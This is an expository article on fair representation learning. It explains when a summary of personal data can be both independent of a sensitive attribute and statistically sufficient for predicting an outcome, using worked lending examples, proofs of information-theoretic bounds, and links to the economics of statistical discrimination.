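# Fair and sufficient representations when the outcome is independent of a sensitive attribute

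## What do "fair", "sufficient" and "independent" mean here?

Fair representation learning is a field of machine learning and statistics that studies how to summarise personal data. An organisation that wants to predict something about people, such as who will repay a loan, first turns each person's record into a summary, called a representation, and then predicts from the summary alone. The representation should carry no information about a sensitive attribute such as sex or race, but should keep everything in the record that helps with the prediction. Researchers usually expect these two demands to conflict, because outcome and attribute tend to be related. If one group repays less often than another, a good forecast of repayment also gives some information about a person's group. The question here is what happens when outcome and attribute are unrelated.

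Suppose a lender has applicants from two groups, with 60% in group 1 and 40% in group 2. In both groups, exactly 80% repay. The lender wants to know whether it can replace each applicant's file with a summary that reveals nothing about the applicant's group but predicts repayment as well as the full file does.

Deleting the group label from the data is not enough to produce a fair summary, because other entries can reveal the group. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, mention postcodes, language use and grade point averages, all of which let an algorithm partly infer who belongs to which group. A fair summary must also leave out what these entries reveal about the group.

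### Two kinds of independence

X stands for the features, the data in the file that the lender may use. Y is the outcome, 1 for repayment and 0 for default. A is the sensitive attribute, here the group, which X may or may not include. R is the representation, a function of X and possibly of random noise unrelated to the applicant, such as a coin toss.

Two variables are independent, written Y ⊥ A, when the probability of each combination of values is the product of the separate probabilities:

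P(Y = y, A = a) = P(Y = y) · P(A = a) for all y and a.

Learning someone's group then does nothing to the odds that they repay. For the lender's applicants the probabilities are these:

| | Repays (Y = 1) | Defaults (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Group 2 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The top left cell is 0.60 × 0.80, and the other three are calculated the same way. Machine learning researchers call the outcome a "label", so Y here is an independent label. For a yes/no outcome, independence means that every group has the same base rate. Perfect independence between the true outcome and the attribute rarely holds in practice, according to *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026). The table covers only Y and A, not the contents of the files.

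Conditional independence applies the same product rule separately within each value of a third variable. Y ⊥ X given R means that

P(Y = y, X = x | R = r) = P(Y = y | R = r) · P(X = x | R = r),

so that for anyone who has R, the rest of X no longer shifts the odds of Y. Suppose the file holds just two facts, whether the applicant has a steady job and whether they own a car, and let R be the job alone.

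| File (X) | Share of applicants | Repays | Defaults | Repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job, car | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.045 | 90% |
| Steady job, no car | 0.30 | 0.270 | 0.030 | 90% |
| Irregular work, car | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 50% |
| Irregular work, no car | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 50% |

Car owners repay more often than other people (about 83% compared with about 77%) only because they are more likely to have steady jobs. Among people with steady jobs, 90% repay whether or not they own a car, and among the rest, 50% repay either way.

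Here two variables are dependent overall but independent given a third. The reverse can also happen. In Baer and colleagues' loan model, the interest rate is independent of the applicant's race, but the two become dependent among people who repaid, or among people who defaulted, because race and the interest rate both influence repayment.

### Fair: R ⊥ A

A representation is fair if R ⊥ A. The reason for defining it this way lies in the predictions that follow. A prediction Ŷ satisfies demographic parity if it has the same distribution in every group, which for a lender who simply approves or refuses means approving the same share of each. Any prediction that uses a fair R and nothing else has this property, whatever the rule behind it. *FairNVT* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, gives the argument in one line. At more length, for a representation with separate values r:

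P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Σᵣ P(Ŷ = 1 | R = r) · P(R = r | A = a) = Σᵣ P(Ŷ = 1 | R = r) · P(R = r).

The first equality holds because the rule has only R to go on, so people with the same R get the same treatment whatever their group. The second replaces P(R = r | A = a) with P(R = r), which is exactly what R ⊥ A permits. The group a has now dropped out of the right-hand side. If, say, 70% of each group has the summary "high" and 30% "low", and the lender approves all the highs and a random tenth of the lows, then 73% of each group gets a loan. (The lender must not bring the group back in afterwards, for example by setting a different cut-off for each.)

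The converse also holds. If R were not independent of A, some set of values of R would be more common in one group than in another, and a lender who approved exactly the people with those values would violate demographic parity. So a representation is fair exactly when every prediction built from it satisfies demographic parity.

This makes a fair representation attractive as a safeguard. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) describes a setting in which an impartial party builds the representation and a vendor, who sees only the representation, uses it to pursue its own objectives. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) likewise considers third parties whose aims the builder does not know.

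Demographic parity does not restrict who gets approved within each group. A lender could choose good risks in one group and choose at random in the other, and still satisfy it. Another criterion, equalised odds, therefore requires the prediction to be independent of A among people with the same outcome. Future repayers must have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to, and the same rule applies separately to future defaulters.

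Fairness alone is trivially easy to achieve. Write the same word on every file and R is independent of everything.

### Sufficient: Y ⊥ X given R

A representation R is sufficient if Y ⊥ X given R. Equivalently, the probability of repayment given the whole file equals the probability given the summary. Zhou, Ip and Huang (2025) observe in *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* that a sufficient representation always exists, since R = X, a photocopy of the file, meets the definition. A fair representation also always exists, since a blank page is fair. The difficulty is to find one representation that is both.

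A photocopy keeps far more than it needs to. The least a sufficient representation can keep is the optimal score, η(X) = P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of repayment given everything in the file. (With more than two possible outcomes, η(X) is the list of their probabilities.) The proof has two short steps, and *An Analysis of Attention via the Lens of Exchangeability* (2022) contains a version of it.

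First, η(X) is sufficient because, by definition, the chance of repayment depends on the file only through η(X). Among applicants with the same score, the other details in the file don't help predict Y.

Second, a sufficient representation determines η(X). Sufficiency means that P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | R). The left-hand side is η(X) and the right-hand side is a function of R, so η(X) is a function of R. This holds even if R contains noise, because noise unrelated to the applicant adds no information about Y beyond what X already gives.

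Every sufficient representation therefore contains the optimal score, and may contain other information. *Trimming the Independent Fat* (2017) describes the smallest sufficient representation as one that groups all the values of X that lead to the same probabilities for Y and keeps only the name of the group. In the table of jobs and cars, the four kinds of file have only two scores, 0.9 and 0.5, so the lender needs to know whether the job is "steady" or "irregular" but doesn't need to know about the car.

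That holds if the lender wants the probabilities themselves, but other users could need less information. Suppose two applicants have repayment probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95. Someone who only has to guess "repays" or "defaults", and who counts all mistakes equally, will guess "repays" for both and does not need the difference, but someone who is penalised for reporting a wrong probability does. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) develops this point in detail and defines sufficiency relative to the loss, the rule that scores errors. Y ⊥ X given R is the stricter version, which covers every loss, so it suits a builder who does not know how others will use the representation. For instance, a lender who loses more on a default than it earns on a repayment will want a cut-off well above one half, and a summary that records only which side of one half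 each applicant falls on would be of little use to it.

Mutual information expresses both demands in bits. The uncertainty, or entropy, of an outcome is H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y). A fair coin has 1 bit, and an 80/20 chance of repayment has 0.72. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average amount by which learning X reduces this uncertainty. In the example, knowing the whole file reduces it from 0.72 bits to 0.60, so I(X; Y) is about 0.12 bits. The job alone gives the same 0.12 bits, and the car alone gives only 0.004. Mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent. A representation R is sufficient exactly when I(R; Y) = I(X; Y), a standard result that *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of self-supervised learning, restates. The lender therefore wants a representation with I(R; A) = 0 and I(R; Y) = I(X; Y).

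### The other "sufficiency"

Unfortunately the fairness literature also uses the word "sufficiency" for something else, namely Y ⊥ A given the prediction. Baer and colleagues define it under that name, next to demographic parity and equalised odds. A clearer name is calibration within groups: among applicants with the same score, the same share repays in every group. (A stricter form also requires the score to be right, so that of the people with a score of 0.7, 70% repay in each group.)

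The two conditions differ only in that one has X where the other has A, but a score can satisfy the one with A without satisfying the one with X. Suppose the lender gives every applicant a score of 80%. In both groups 80% repay, so the score is perfectly calibrated within groups. But it gives no information about which applicants will repay, so it is useless as a summary of the file and far from sufficient in the statistical sense.

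### Where the question comes from

The statistical sense is much older. Cook (2007), in *Fisher Lecture*, traces it to a 1922 article by the statistician R. A. Fisher, who wanted a statistic to summarise "the whole of the relevant information" in a sample. Fisher meant information relevant to an unknown parameter of a model, such as the mean of a population. Li (1991), in *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction*, focused instead on the outcome in a regression. Li looked for a few weighted sums of the features such that, given those sums, the outcome is independent of the features. The sums are then as informative for prediction as the original features. Li wanted to reduce the number of features because data become sparse when there are many, and because people can't view a plot in ten dimensions. In simulations with 400 observations, the method reduced ten features to two. The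 field that grew out of this work is called sufficient dimension reduction, and for a long time fairness played no part in it.

The idea of a fair representation comes from machine learning. Zemel and colleagues pursued the competing goals of encoding as much as possible about each person while hiding whether that person belonged to a protected group. They also wanted the representation to allow accurate predictions, for example of credit class in a dataset of 1,000 German bank customers. Statistical sufficiency is a narrower requirement, because a sufficient representation can discard anything that has no bearing on Y. One might therefore expect it to be easier to reconcile with fairness.

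*Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis* (2025) combines the two lines of work. It splits the directions in feature space that matter for the outcome into a part shared with the sensitive attribute and a part that is not. When nothing is shared, removing the attribute's information does not reduce predictive power.

Zhou and colleagues apply a similar picture to the outcome and the attribute. They draw the information about Y and the information about A as two circles. If Y depends on A, the circles overlap. A sufficient representation has to keep the overlap and a fair one has to discard it, so the best option is a compromise. If Y is independent of A, the circles don't overlap, and an ideal representation could contain all the information about Y and none about A. Zhou and colleagues support the picture with a theorem to the same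 effect. On this view, the lender can have its summary simply because the two groups repay at the same rate.

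## When does an independent label allow a representation to be both fair and sufficient?

The proof of Zhou and colleagues' theorem has a gap in its first line, where they infer from Y ⊥ A that some representation is both sufficient and fair. The rest of the proof shows that such a representation minimises their training objective, which is true if one exists. But Y ⊥ A involves only outcomes and groups, and a representation has to come from the features X, so proving that one exists also requires an assumption about X. Any one of at least three different assumptions is enough, though some are more plausible than others.

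### Outcomes that the features determine

Suppose an applicant's file is enough to determine with certainty whether they will repay. Then Y = f(X) for some function f, and Y is a noiseless label. The optimal score η(X) is 1 for everyone who will repay and 0 for everyone who won't, so it equals Y. The representation R = f(X) is sufficient because nothing else in the file can improve a prediction that is already certain. Since R = Y, R is independent of A exactly when Y is. For example, if 80% of applicants in each group repay, a summary containing only the word "repays" or "defaults" is both fair and sufficient.

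Because f discards the rest of the file, it doesn't matter if that part includes the group label or if the group influences every other entry in it. The outcome Y also doesn't have to be yes/no. It could be a credit grade or a sum of money.

*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies this noiseless setting as Y and A become dependent. It assumes that X determines both A and Y, so any loss comes from the representation and not from uninformative features.

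Each representation R can be plotted as a point on a plane. The horizontal coordinate is I(Y; R), the information about the outcome, which runs from 0 to H(Y), and the vertical coordinate is I(A; R), the information about the group, which runs from 0 to H(A). A representation that records nothing is at the bottom left, and one that keeps the whole file is at the top right. The lender wants the bottom right corner, where the representation keeps all the information about repayment and none about the group. The achievable points form a convex region because the lender can toss a biased coin for each applicant to choose between any two representations, and record which one was used. The result lies on the straight line between the two points.

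For binary Y and A, Zhao and colleagues locate two points on the edge of this region. Write Δ for the base-rate gap, the difference between the two groups' repayment rates. The most that a fair representation can keep about the outcome is

max I(Y; R) subject to I(A; R) = 0, which equals H(Y) − Δ · H(A).

The least that a representation must leak about the group, if it keeps everything about the outcome, is

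min I(A; R) subject to I(Y; R) = H(Y), which equals I(A; Y).

The formula for the leak has a short proof. If I(Y; R) = H(Y), then no uncertainty about Y remains for someone who has R, so Y is a function of R. Attaching Y to R therefore adds nothing, and

I(A; R) = I(A; R, Y) = I(A; Y) + I(A; R | Y) ≥ I(A; Y).

The middle step is the chain rule for mutual information. The inequality holds because I(A; R | Y), the extra information that R gives about the group once Y is known, cannot be negative. Choosing R = Y makes that term zero, so the minimum is I(A; Y) exactly. (Zhao and colleagues print a different chain of steps with a slip in it. They expand H(Y, R | A) as H(Y | A) + H(Y | R, A), where the last term should be H(R | Y, A). The theorem itself is correct.)

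In a version of the lender example where 88% of group 1 and 68% of group 2 repay, Δ = 0.2. Group 1 still makes up 60% of applicants, so the overall repayment rate is still 80%.

| Bits | Δ = 0.2 (88% and 68% repay) | Δ = 0 (80% and 80% repay) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the outcome, H(Y) | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| Uncertainty about the group, H(A) | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Most that a fair R can keep about Y | 0.528 | 0.722 |
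| Least that a fully informative R leaks about A | 0.043 | 0 |

With Δ = 0 both points move into the bottom right corner, and R = Y sits there.

With Δ = 0.2, fairness costs 0.194 bits, more than a quarter of the information about repayment. Yet repayment carries only 0.043 bits about the group. The picture of two overlapping circles would lead one to expect a loss of 0.043 bits, as if the overlap were a separate piece that the lender could cut out. It isn't, and the best fair representation shows why. It gives each applicant one of three marks:

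| Mark | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 68% of the group, all repay | 68% of the group, all repay |
| Unclear | 20% of the group, all repay | 20% of the group, all default |
| Bad | 12% of the group, all default | 12% of the group, all default |

Each mark is equally common in both groups, so the marks are fair. To achieve this, the lender has to mark some of group 1's repayers, chosen at random, as "unclear", along with some of group 2's defaulters. Of the applicants marked "unclear", 60% repay and 40% default, which leaves 0.971 bits of uncertainty about each of them. They make up a fifth of all applicants, so the average over all applicants is 0.194 bits. When Δ = 0, no applicants are marked "unclear".

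The loss in accuracy also depends on the sizes of the groups, through H(A), and is greatest when the groups are equal in size. Zhao and colleagues explain that if one group is very small, the errors can fall mainly on that group and barely affect the average.

For numerical outcomes, information is measured by variance. If R does not help predict the average value of A, it can account for at most a share 1 − ρ² of the variance of Y, where ρ is the correlation between Y and A. With a correlation of 0.5, R leaves at least a quarter of the variance unexplained. With zero correlation, the bound does not imply any loss.

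The assumption of a noiseless label may be nearly right for a question such as whether a photograph shows someone wearing glasses. It describes lending poorly, and Zhao and colleagues have a further bound for noisy outcomes. They test their binary theorems on the UCI Adult data, US census records from 1994 in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000. The gap is close to 0.2, and their formula allows a fair representation to hold up to 0.628 bits about income. The best of the four representations they trained held 0.216 bits and leaked 0.092 bits about sex. They conclude that all four are suboptimal, but this assumes that the census record determines a person's income. It surely doesn't, so some of the missing information was probably never in the record.

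### What a zero base-rate gap leaves open

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a bound that holds for noisy outcomes too. If a yes/no prediction satisfies demographic parity, then the error rates in the two groups add up to at least Δ:

Err₁ + Err₂ ≥ Δ.

Suppose the lender predicts repayment for 70% of each group. In group 1, where 88% repay, it must be wrong about at least 18% of people. In group 2, where 68% repay, it must be wrong about at least 2%. These minimums add up to 20%, and no other prediction rate gives a lower total. In general, if the lender predicts repayment for a share q of each group and the repayment rates are p₁ and p₂, the error rates are at least |p₁ − q| and |q − p₂|, which add up to at least |p₁ − p₂| = Δ. So at least one group has an error rate of Δ/2 or more.

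The three marks reach this limit. A lender who counts "unclear" as "repays" makes no mistakes in group 1 but misclassifies 20% of group 2.

When Δ = 0, the inequality becomes Err₁ + Err₂ ≥ 0, which always holds, so the bound places no constraint on the errors, as Zhao and Gordon note. This doesn't prove that fairness requires no loss of accuracy when base rates are equal, because a lower bound of zero is compatible with any amount of error. In the example with equal rates, a lender who approves everybody satisfies demographic parity but misclassifies 20% of each group.

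Even when Δ is not zero, actual errors can be far above the bound. Zhao and Gordon trained a network on the Adult data together with an adversary, a second network trained to predict a person's sex from the representation. With the strongest adversarial penalty, the parity gap (the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes) fell from 0.189 to 0.028, while the sum of the two groups' error rates rose from 0.275 to 0.360. When predictions satisfy parity only approximately, the bound is Δ minus the parity gap, which in this case is 0.197 − 0.028 = 0.169. More than half of the 0.360 is therefore error that the bound does not require. Without the adversary, the bound is 0.008 and the error sum is 0.275.

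The bound misses so much because it depends only on Y and A. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) distinguishes two trade-offs. The "label-space trade-off" is the best that an oracle could do if it did not have to work from the features. The "data-space trade-off" is the best that anyone can do with X, and it is never better than the oracle's. An independent label removes the conflict for the oracle, which can report Y, but not necessarily for the lender, who has only the file. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) characterises the exact minimum error under demographic parity, with noisy outcomes and any number of groups, for classifiers that know each person's group.

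### Separate features for the outcome and the attribute

With a noisy label, R = Y is no longer available, because no function of the file equals Y. A fair and sufficient representation still exists if the features come in two blocks, X = (U, V), that meet three conditions:

1. The outcome depends on the file only through U, so P(Y | U, V) = P(Y | U).
2. The attribute depends on the file only through V, so P(A | U, V) = P(A | V).
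3. The blocks are independent, U ⊥ V.

The representation is R = U. It is sufficient by condition 1. To see that it is fair, average over the values of V:

P(A = a | U = u) = Σᵥ P(A = a | U = u, V = v) · P(V = v | U = u)
= Σᵥ P(A = a | V = v) · P(V = v)
= P(A = a).

The second line uses condition 2 for one factor and condition 3 for the other. The result does not depend on u, so U ⊥ A.

Suppose the lender's file contains the applicant's job, with the same figures as before, and a postcode in place of the car. Half the applicants live in the north, where 90% belong to group 1, and half in the south, where 30% do. If job and postcode are unrelated, then 75% of each group have steady jobs. The postcode is a good predictor of the group, but the lender can drop it without predicting repayment any less well. The base rates are also equal, at 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%, provided that anything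 else affecting repayment is unrelated to the group.

In their simulations with an independent label, Zhou and colleagues generate fifty independent features and let Y and A depend on different ones.

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, similarly divide medical images into the visible signs of a disease and the features that the sensitive attribute causes. They call the data unbiased if, given the signs of disease, the other features do not help to predict the label. According to their lemma, a network that is trained without a fairness constraint and keeps only what is relevant to the label has a fair representation exactly when the data are unbiased. Their definition corresponds to condition 1 and so gives sufficiency. Fairness also requires the signs of disease to be independent of the attribute. This holds in the paper's diagram of unbiased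 data, where the attribute affects neither the disease nor how it looks.

An image can reveal a lot about the attribute without breaking these conditions, as long as it does so through the other block. Jones and Glocker trained classifiers to recognise a patient's sex. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.986 on one set of chest X-rays but only 0.642 on photographs of the retina. Neither score determines whether a fair and sufficient representation exists. That depends on whether the group changes the signs of disease themselves. In one of their examples, hospitals in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages, so the same disease looks different depending on where the patient lives. The blocks would then stay mixed even if disease were equally common in every place.

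### Features that depend on the attribute only through the outcome

The remaining case assumes X ⊥ A given Y. People who repay have the same mix of files in both groups, and so do people who default. Combined with Y ⊥ A, this gives

P(X = x, Y = y, A = a) = P(x | y, a) · P(y | a) · P(a)
= P(x | y) · P(y) · P(a)
= P(x, y) · P(a).

The pair (X, Y) is therefore independent of A, and so is X alone. The representation R = X, which copies the whole file, is now both fair and sufficient. Any other summary of the file is also fair.

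An identity from Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, shows where the base rates come in. They state it for scores, but it holds for any summary. The difference between the distributions in group 1 and group 2 is

p₁ · (difference between the groups among repayers)
+ (1 − p₁) · (difference between the groups among defaulters)
+ (p₁ − p₂) · (difference between repayers and defaulters in group 2).

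If X ⊥ A given Y, only the last line remains. It is the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference in the summary between the two outcomes, which is what makes the summary useful for prediction. In the lender's data, about 84% of repayers and 38% of defaulters have steady jobs, a difference of 47 percentage points. If those shares were the same in both groups and the base-rate gap were 0.2, steady jobs would be about 9 points more common in group 1. If the base rates were equal, steady jobs would be equally common in both groups.

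In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) train the representation R so that R ⊥ A given Y, instead of requiring this of the input data. They prove that any classifier built on such an R has a parity gap no larger than Δ, the difference in base rates between the groups. When the label is independent of A, Δ is zero and parity is exact. The condition is easier to meet for R than for the input data, because training can discard features that differ between the groups. But a constant representation also meets it, so sufficiency is no longer guaranteed.

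For the whole file, X ⊥ A given Y is a very demanding condition. Together with the independent label, it implies that the file contains no information about the group, so a lender whose files met it would not need a fair representation. A file that includes the group label or a revealing postcode fails the condition.

The assumptions that join Y ⊥ A in the three cases are these:

| Added assumption | Representation that is fair and sufficient | May the file reveal the group? |
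|---|---|---|
| The features determine the outcome, Y = f(X) | f(X), the outcome itself | Yes, in any way |
| Independent blocks of features carry the information about Y and about A | The block that carries Y | Yes, through the other block |
| The features have the same distribution in every group among people with the same outcome, X ⊥ A given Y | The whole file, X | No |

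## Why can a representation fail to be both even when the label is independent?

If none of those three assumptions holds, the lender may have no summary that is both fair and sufficient, even when the label is independent. Equal base rates remove only one source of difference between the groups, the last term in the identity of Matsui Smola and Smola. Repayers' files may still differ between the groups, and so may defaulters' files. Explanations of the conflict often cover only unequal base rates. For example, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that when base rates differ, a fair representation puts an upper limit on predictive performance.

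Every sufficient R determines the optimal score η(X), so if R were also independent of A, η(X) would be too. If the scores have different distributions in the two groups, then no representation the lender could choose is both fair and sufficient. The following examples are small enough to check by hand. They label the groups 1 and 0, so A is binary, like Y.

### An entry that mixes the outcome with the group

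Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, consider images that arise from several independent factors, such as an object's shape and colour. One factor is the outcome Y and another is the sensitive attribute A, so Y ⊥ A by assumption. They prove that even a perfect classifier can violate demographic parity in this setting. In their counterexample, Y and A are independent bits and X = min(Y, A), so X is 1 only when Y and A are both 1.

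In terms of lending, suppose that only the banks that serve group 1 report to the credit bureau. The applicant's file has a single entry X, which is 1 if the bureau has a record of loans repaid. Only repayers from group 1 have such a record. If half of all applicants are in group 1 and half of each group repays, there are four equally common kinds of applicant:

| Outcome Y | Group A | Entry X = min(Y, A) | Share of applicants |
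|---|---|---|---|
| Repays (1) | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Repays (1) | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Defaults (0) | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Defaults (0) | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

Everyone with X = 1 repays, so η(1) = 1. Of the three kinds of applicant with X = 0, one repays, so η(0) = 1/3. In group 1, half the applicants have X = 1 and half have X = 0, so the mean score is ½ · 1 + ½ · ⅓ = 2/3. In group 0, everyone has X = 0, so the mean score is 1/3. The true repayment rate is 1/2 in both groups.

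Locatello and colleagues call a classifier perfect if it predicts "repays" with probability exactly η(X). The share of "repays" predictions in each group then equals the group's mean score, which is 2/3 in one group and 1/3 in the other. A lender who approves everyone with a score above one half creates a larger gap, approving half of group 1 and nobody in group 0.

The choice of one half for both probabilities isn't essential. If a share b of each group repays and a share q of applicants belongs to group 1, the difference in mean scores is

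b(1 − b) / (1 − qb),

which is positive unless everybody repays or nobody does. With the lender's usual figures, b = 0.8 and q = 0.6, the mean scores are about 0.92 and 0.62.

The problem arises because X is a common effect of Y and A. Learning the value of a common effect can make two independent causes dependent, as happened with race and the interest rate in the loan model of Baer and colleagues. An applicant from group 1 with no record at the bureau will certainly default, because a repayer from that group would have a record. For an applicant from group 0, a missing record is uninformative, and the chance of repayment is still 1/2. The lender can't tell these cases apart, so it assigns everyone without a record the average chance of repayment, ⅓ · 0 + ⅔ · ½ = 1/3, which is too high for those from group 1 and too low for those from group 0.

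A cleverer representation can't help here. Locatello and colleagues warn that such cases "may not allow for good and fair predictions" whatever the representation, and this is one that doesn't. Everyone in group 0 has X = 0, while some people in group 1 have X = 1. For R to have the same distribution in both groups, the lender must give applicants with X = 1 the same mix of summaries as applicants with X = 0. But then R is unrelated to X, and the summary contains no information about the applicant, only possibly some random noise.

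Locatello and colleagues favour disentangled representations, which store each independent factor in a separate component, and their experiments found that these were associated with fairer predictions. If one component depended only on Y and another only on A, a classifier could ignore the second. A single bit that is the minimum of the two factors can't be split this way, and they acknowledge in a footnote that disentanglement may not help in such cases. They also point out that real data may satisfy assumptions that their counterexample doesn't. This is a fair point because the theorem shows only that failure is possible, not that it is common.

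### How large is the gap in mean scores?

The law of total covariance gives a general formula for the gap. It splits the covariance of Y and A into two parts:

Cov(Y, A) = E[Cov(Y, A | X)] + Cov(E[Y | X], E[A | X]).

The first part is the average covariance among people with identical files. The second is the covariance across different files, which is positive if files with high repayment rates also tend to come from group 1.

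When Y ⊥ A, the left-hand side is zero, so the two parts cancel. Since E[Y | X] is the score η(X),

Cov(η(X), E[A | X]) = −E[Cov(Y, A | X)].

The left-hand side equals Cov(η(X), A), because η(X) is a function of X and so has no covariance with the part of A that X leaves unexplained. For a yes/no attribute with P(A = 1) = q, writing out the definition gives

Cov(η(X), A) = q(1 − q) · (mean score in group 1 − mean score in group 0),

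and q(1 − q) is the variance of A. Dividing by it gives

E[η(X) | A = 1] − E[η(X) | A = 0] = −E[Cov(Y, A | X)] / Var(A).

In the example, all applicants with X = 1 have the same outcome and belong to the same group, so the covariance among them is 0. Among applicants with X = 0, a third repay and a third are in group 1, but nobody in group 1 repays, so the covariance is 0 − ⅓ · ⅓ = −1/9. These applicants are three quarters of the total, so the average covariance is −1/12. Dividing its size by the variance of A, which is 1/4, gives 1/3, the gap found above.

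The minus sign has a simple explanation. If people from group 1 repay less often than people from group 0 with identical files, a score that depends only on the file overrates group 1 and underrates group 0. As the true rates are equal, group 1 ends up with the higher mean score. (If the base rates differ, the formula still holds once the base-rate gap is added to the right-hand side.)

If the file includes the group label, people with identical files belong to the same group, so A doesn't vary among them. Every conditional covariance is then zero, and by the formula the mean scores are equal.

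Adding the group to the file does not solve the lender's problem. In the example, X becomes the pair (min(Y, A), A). Every applicant in group 1 gets a score of 1 or 0, because the bureau's record reveals their outcome. Every applicant in group 0 gets a score of 1/2, because their record is always blank. Both means are now 1/2, but fairness requires the whole distribution of R to be the same in both groups, and the two groups have no scores in common.

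### Equal means, unequal spreads

A less extreme example has records that are merely worse for one group. Y and A are again independent fair bits. The file is X = (M, A), where M is a measurement of the outcome, such as a credit check. In group 0, M always equals Y. In group 1 it is wrong 30% of the time, for repayers and defaulters alike. The scores are as follows:

| | Score if M = 1 | Score if M = 0 | Mean score | Variance of the score |
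|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 (accurate check) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Group 1 (check wrong 30% of the time) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.04 |

Half of each group has M = 1, so a lender with a cut-off of 0.5 approves half of each group and satisfies demographic parity. With a cut-off of 0.8 or 0.2, the lender still approves half of group 0, but approves nobody in group 1 at 0.8 and everybody in group 1 at 0.2. A lender could therefore test a model at 0.5, find no disparity, and then create a large one by raising the cut-off to 0.8.

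No score occurs in both groups, so anyone who knows an applicant's score also knows their group. Every sufficient representation determines the score, so here it also reveals the group, even though group and repayment are independent. The group predicts how reliable the credit check is, and a sufficient representation has to keep that information.

Suppose the lender deletes the group label and keeps only M. Since M = 1 for half of each group, M is fair. It is also sufficient for the reduced file, because the file contains nothing else. The score is then 0.85 for M = 1 and 0.15 for M = 0. But M isn't sufficient for the original file, since it combines people who are certain to repay with people who have a 70% chance. Sufficiency is relative to a particular set of features, so the lender can satisfy the definition by discarding data first, but the information in that data is still lost.

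Whether Y and A are independent given X does not determine whether a fair and sufficient representation exists. In the reduced file, they are dependent given X. Among people with M = 1, those in group 0 repay more often (covariance −0.075), and among people with M = 0, those in group 1 repay more often (covariance +0.075). The two covariances cancel, so the groups have equal mean scores and, in this case, equal score distributions. In the original file, Y and A are independent given X because X includes A, yet no fair and sufficient representation exists.

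Deleting the label works here only because exactly half of the applicants repay. If 80% of each group repaid, M would be 1 for 80% of group 0 but for 0.8 · 0.7 + 0.2 · 0.3 = 62% of group 1, so M itself would be unfair. In the bureau example, deleting the label doesn't help at any repayment rate strictly between zero and one.

### The same problem in labour economics

Economists have studied unequal measurement since the 1970s under the name of statistical discrimination. In these theories, employers see workers' skills imperfectly and use group membership to interpret what they see, even though they don't dislike any group. Many of the models assume an independent label on purpose. *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (2025), for instance, always compares populations with the same distribution of skills, to separate what happens in the labour market from inequalities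 that arise earlier in life.

The original model comes from *The statistical theory of racism and sexism* (Phelps, 1972). An employer gives each applicant a test, and the result equals the applicant's true qualification plus a random error. Phelps mainly considers employers who believe that one group is less qualified on average, or that its qualifications vary more. The paper ends with "a further case", in which the test measures one group with less error than the other.

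Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, take up this case. They object to assuming a difference in average ability, because discrimination means unequal pay for equally able workers, and they set the averages equal. If q is a worker's skill, with group mean α, and the test score is y = q + u, where u is an independent error and both q and u are normally distributed, then the employer's best prediction is

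q̂ = (1 − γ) · α + γ · y, with γ = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u)).

The number γ is the reliability of the test. A perfect test has γ = 1 and the employer goes by the score alone. A worthless test has γ = 0 and the employer predicts the group mean for everyone. Suppose the mean skill is 50 in both groups, and the reliability is 0.8 in one and 0.4 in the other. A score of 70 leads to a prediction of 66 for someone in the well-measured group and 58 for someone in the badly measured group. For a score of 30 the order is reversed, with predictions of 34 and 42. The predictions for the badly measured group lie closer to the mean, just as 0.3 and 0.7 lie closer to one half than 0 and 1 do. (In the credit check example, the squared correlation between M and Y takes the place of γ. It is 1 in group 0 and 0.16 in group 1, and 0.16 is also the ratio of the two variances in the table.)

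If employers set each worker's pay equal to their predicted skill, both groups receive the same average pay. Aigner and Cain conclude that this is not economic discrimination, which they define as a mismatch between a group's average pay and its average productivity. Demographic parity is stricter, since it requires the whole distribution of predictions to be the same in both groups. So an economist and a researcher on fair representations could disagree about whether the same scores are discriminatory.

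The disagreement shrinks when employers do more than pay the predicted value. In one of Aigner and Cain's models, employers dislike risk and reduce pay in proportion to the uncertainty that remains after the test, Var(q) · (1 − γ). This uncertainty is larger for the badly measured group, so that group earns less on average. In another model, employers hire only people whose predicted skill is above a cut-off. In their example, the cut-off is the average, and the test is perfect for one group and uninformative for the other. Half of the first group gets jobs and nobody in the second does. The scores follow the same pattern as in the bureau example once the file includes the group.

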